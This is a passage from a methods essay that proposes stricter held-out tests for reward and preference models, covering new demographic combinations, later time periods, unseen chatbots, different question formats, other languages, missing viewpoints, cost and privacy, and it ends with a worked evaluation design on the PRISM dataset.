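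PARADE's test on new combinations of attributes hardly differed from its standard test. The 700 people in the training data had 678 different profiles, and 915 of the 1,000 people set aside for testing had a new combination of familiar attributes. The standard test therefore already consisted mostly of new combinations, many of which may have differed from a training profile in only one of the eight attributes. The results were also close. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on single answers was 47.6% on new combinations and 48.4% on the standard test, and the distances from the real distributions were 0.169 and 0.172.

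Researchers could look for interactions between attributes by removing everyone with a particular pair, such as young women, and keeping young men and older women. The survey must have enough people in the removed group to estimate that group's answers well. The World Values Survey file that Cao, Pan and colleagues used has about 97,000 respondents, so they could run this test without collecting new data.

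### A later period

Opinions change over time, and a random split can't show whether a model still predicts them after they change, because it puts old and new judgements in both the training and test sets. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that checks recommendation datasets for this kind of leakage. In Diginetica, a widely used dataset, holding out each user's last action made the training and test periods overlap completely, and leakage from the future affected 89% of the test items. Preference datasets with dates would benefit from the same check.

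HORIZON is a good template for a better test. Goel and colleagues combined Amazon reviews from all product categories, covering about 54 million users, and set a cutoff in 2020. They trained each system once, on purchases that 100,000 shoppers made before the cutoff, and tested it on all four combinations of known or new shoppers and purchases before or after the cutoff. The table shows how often SASRec, a transformer-based recommender, included the right product in its ten suggestions.

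| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers in the training data | 34.1% | 6.2% |
| New shoppers | 26.2% | 6.7% |

The system's score fell by about 8 points with new shoppers and by about 28 in the later period. Subtracting both from 34.1% would give a score below zero, but the actual score with both changes was slightly higher than with the later period alone. The drop for new shoppers also differed between systems. BERT4Rec, another recommender, nearly matched SASRec on known shoppers before the cutoff (33.9%) but scored only 17.8% on new ones.

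The size of the drop over time probably doesn't apply to reward models. These recommenders know each product only by an ID number, so they have learned nothing about products that appeared after the cutoff. Goel and colleagues attribute much of the loss to this. A reward model reads text and can recognize a familiar argument about a new event. The tests before and after the cutoff also differ slightly, since the earlier ones use each shopper's last purchase and the later ones use every purchase.

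For preferences, the most informative data would come from asking the same people the same questions again after a year or more. The baseline would be to predict that everyone repeats their old answer. If 85% of people do, a model that is right 80% of the time is worse than the baseline. Keswani and colleagues trained on one session and tested on later ones, but their sessions covered two weeks at most, and they recommend longer periods. They also ask which preference a model should match when someone changes their mind. A new answer that comes from reflection is probably a better target than one that comes from fatigue, but it is rarely possible to tell which it was from choices alone.

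*HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, includes a user's old preference among the possible answers when that preference has changed. Researchers can then distinguish a model that failed to update from one that never learned the preference.

Data for testing generalization to later periods are rare. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) lists the shortage of public datasets with precise dates as a main obstacle to research on change over time in general. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) uses an American panel study that interviewed people in six waves from 1986 to 2019. But if a language model's pretraining text runs to 2025, that text may already describe how opinion changed over those years, so the test answers must be newer than the text.

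### Responses from unfamiliar chatbots

Developers use reward models to train new chatbots, whose responses are missing from the preference data. *CHARM* (2025) compared average rewards with chatbots' ratings from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and found that reward models score some chatbots higher than those votes justify. Leaving some chatbots' responses out of a reward model's training data, then testing the model on them, would show whether it rewards good responses or only the style of chatbots that people tended to like.

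PRISM already allows this test. Its 21 language models form 210 possible pairings. If researchers hold out four models, 136 pairings remain for training, 68 include one held-out model, and six include two. PRISM's opening prompts supply roughly 39,000 response pairs, so about 1,100 would come from two held-out models if all pairings were equally common. Repeating this with five sets of models would raise the total to about 6,300. Models from one developer often write alike, so each developer's models should stay in the same set.

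Results on pairs with two new writers matter most, because on mixed pairs a reward model could do well or badly just by favouring the writer from its training data.

### Ratings, choices and free text

If a model has learned what people care about, its predictions should stay accurate when researchers ask about preferences in a different way. Someone who values frankness should rate frank answers highly, choose them over tactful ones, and mention frankness when explaining the choice. A model trained and tested on ratings might instead have learned how people use the rating scale.

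Among the studies in the table, PLURAL, the dataset of Agarwal and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether preferences learned from one kind of question predict answers to another. Its training data come from survey answers, and its tests use written dilemmas. In a cleaner test, the same people would rate some pairs, choose between the options in others and answer a third set in their own words, with pairs assigned to each method at random. Researchers should also present a few pairs to each person by two of these methods. If people's own ratings predict their choices only 80% of the time, a model trained on ratings is unlikely to do better.

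Free-text explanations are also the most direct evidence of people's reasons. Raters who haven't seen the model's output could sort the explanations into a few types, and researchers could then check whether the model's reward changes when the feature a person mentioned changes. People aren't always right about why they chose something, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate further rather than to fail the model automatically.

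The way researchers question the model can also affect the result. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the probabilities a model assigns to the options, the answers it gives when sampled, and the percentages it states when asked are different measurements. A model could pass a test that uses one of them and fail the same test with another.

### Languages and people outside the usual samples

Holding out a language from preference training would show whether a reward model responds to what an answer means or to phrases that English-speaking annotators like. As in the tests on countries, researchers would need to separate the effects of language and country, ideally with bilingual annotators, and compare the model's scores in both languages before and after preference training.

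Ku and colleagues worked entirely in Mandarin. Of two models with 27 billion parameters, the one with stronger Chinese training scored 52.1%, while the other scored 47.6%, barely above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. Ku and colleagues attribute the difference to the Chinese training data, though the models also differ in other ways.

The data came from a nationally representative telephone survey, which can reach people who never join an online panel. But such people can still be lost during analysis. The researchers excluded respondents with too many missing answers, which left only 593 to 610 of the 1,206 for each predicted question. If people with little interest in politics skip more questions, the test left out many of those whose views are hardest to predict.

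*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) provides indirect evidence that this matters. It tested 17 language models on the preferences of 6,919 Reddit communities and found that they were less accurate for communities with fewer subscribers. Everyone on Reddit is online, however, so the result concerns people models have little text about and doesn't cover people who are hard to survey.

To test the second group properly, researchers would need to interview people by telephone or in person, and ask some members of an online panel the same questions in the same way. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether answers differed because the people were different or because one group heard the questions and the other read them on a screen. Chatbot responses would have to be short enough to read aloud.

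### Views that no option expresses

People can only choose among the responses they see. If all four responses about assisted dying favour legalizing it, an opponent will probably pick the one with the strictest safeguards, and the data will record a preference for strict safeguards. A model that learns this mistaken preference will still score well on held-out pairs with similar responses.

An average can hide a model's failure to represent a view, even when that view is among the options. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only 10% of the probability, but it gives no weight to an answer that 10% of the group chose.

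To find missing views, researchers could first let participants reject every response and write their own. They could then ask other members of the same group to confirm that the view is a real one, and test reward models on pairs that include it. Wu and Bodhwani propose a similar benchmark, in which several groups suggest views on the same question and record which ones they find relevant or defensible. Among the 29 papers that met their strictest criteria, four examined whether a model covers the range of people's views, all for a general population rather than a particular country or group.

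### Cost, small groups and privacy

The obvious objection to these tests is their cost. Keswani and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour. If a comparison takes a minute, 22 comparisons cost $4.40 per person, or about $4,000 for 900 people, before recruitment fees. In their study, 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed at least three sessions. At that rate, about 300 of the 900 would return for a second round, which would cost another $1,300. That round could cover three of the missing tests by repeating some comparisons, presenting others in a new way and adding responses from new chatbots. Fewer people might return after a year than after a few days, and those who do may be unusually conscientious.

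Small groups are harder to deal with because each added attribute divides the sample further, and an estimate based on 20 people is very rough. Researchers can still test combinations without a precise estimate for each one, by averaging the model's error over many combinations and subtracting the error that sampling alone would produce. Wu and Bodhwani recommend publishing the size of every group, comparing coarse and fine groupings on the same questions, and using data from larger groups to help estimate results for small ones, provided the researchers state how.

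Privacy is the most serious objection. Researchers need to know which judgements came from the same person to hold out people, and they need to know each person's attributes to hold out combinations of them. In the survey data that Cao, Pan and colleagues used, 700 people had 678 different profiles, so at least 656 of them had a profile that nobody else in the sample shared. Anyone who knew the eight ordinary facts in one of those profiles could find that person's answers.

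Some of the tests need much less information. A dataset's owners could randomly assign each annotator to one of five groups and publish only the group number with each judgement. Others could then hold out people without being able to link one person's judgements. But they could not calculate margins of error that account for repeated judgements by the same person, or adapt a model to someone's earlier choices. For those purposes, the owners could keep the identities on their own server and run submitted models there.

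### A design that fits PRISM

PRISM is large enough for a test with new people and new issues that needs no new judgements:

1. Keep the 70% of conversations whose opening prompts Kirk and colleagues sorted into 22 topics, about 5,600 in all. Drop the rest, since some may concern a held-out topic.
2. Divide the 1,500 participants into five groups at random. Divide the topics into five groups of four or five, with related topics together.
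3. Train five reward models, each without one group of people and the topic group of the same number. Train five more, each without one group of people and the next topic group (people 1 and topics 2, and so on, ending with people 5 and topics 1).
4. Test each model on responses to the opening prompts of conversations absent from its training data.

Three models can be tested on a conversation in which someone from people group 1 discusses a topic from topic group 1. The one trained without people group 1 and topic group 1 had no training data on the person or the topic. The one trained without people group 1 and topic group 2 had data on the topic but not the person, and the one trained without people group 5 and topic group 1 had data on the person but not the topic. Because all three are tested on the same choices, differences in difficulty between topics cancel out. This comparison is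 possible for two fifths of the conversations, or about 2,240.

Every model trains on 64% of the data, so none has an advantage from a larger training set. At PRISM's average of about seven pairs per conversation, that is around 26,000 pairs, more than Raj used. This design takes ten training runs, whereas a full rotation would take 25.

If the loss from making both the people and the topics new varies between topics with a standard deviation of 8 points, the 22 topics contribute 1.7 points to the standard error of the estimated loss. If researchers use one pair per conversation and two models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the conversations contribute 0.9 points. The combined standard error is about 1.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of just under 4 points. The test would probably detect a six-point loss but could easily miss a two-point loss.

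To test an adaptive model, researchers would also give it the test person's ratings from topics outside the held-out group, then repeat the test with another participant's ratings instead. PRISM's participants held an average of only 3.7 conversations on the sorted topics, so the model would have few examples. A weak result could mean that people's values don't carry over from one issue to another, or only that the model had too few conversations to learn them from.
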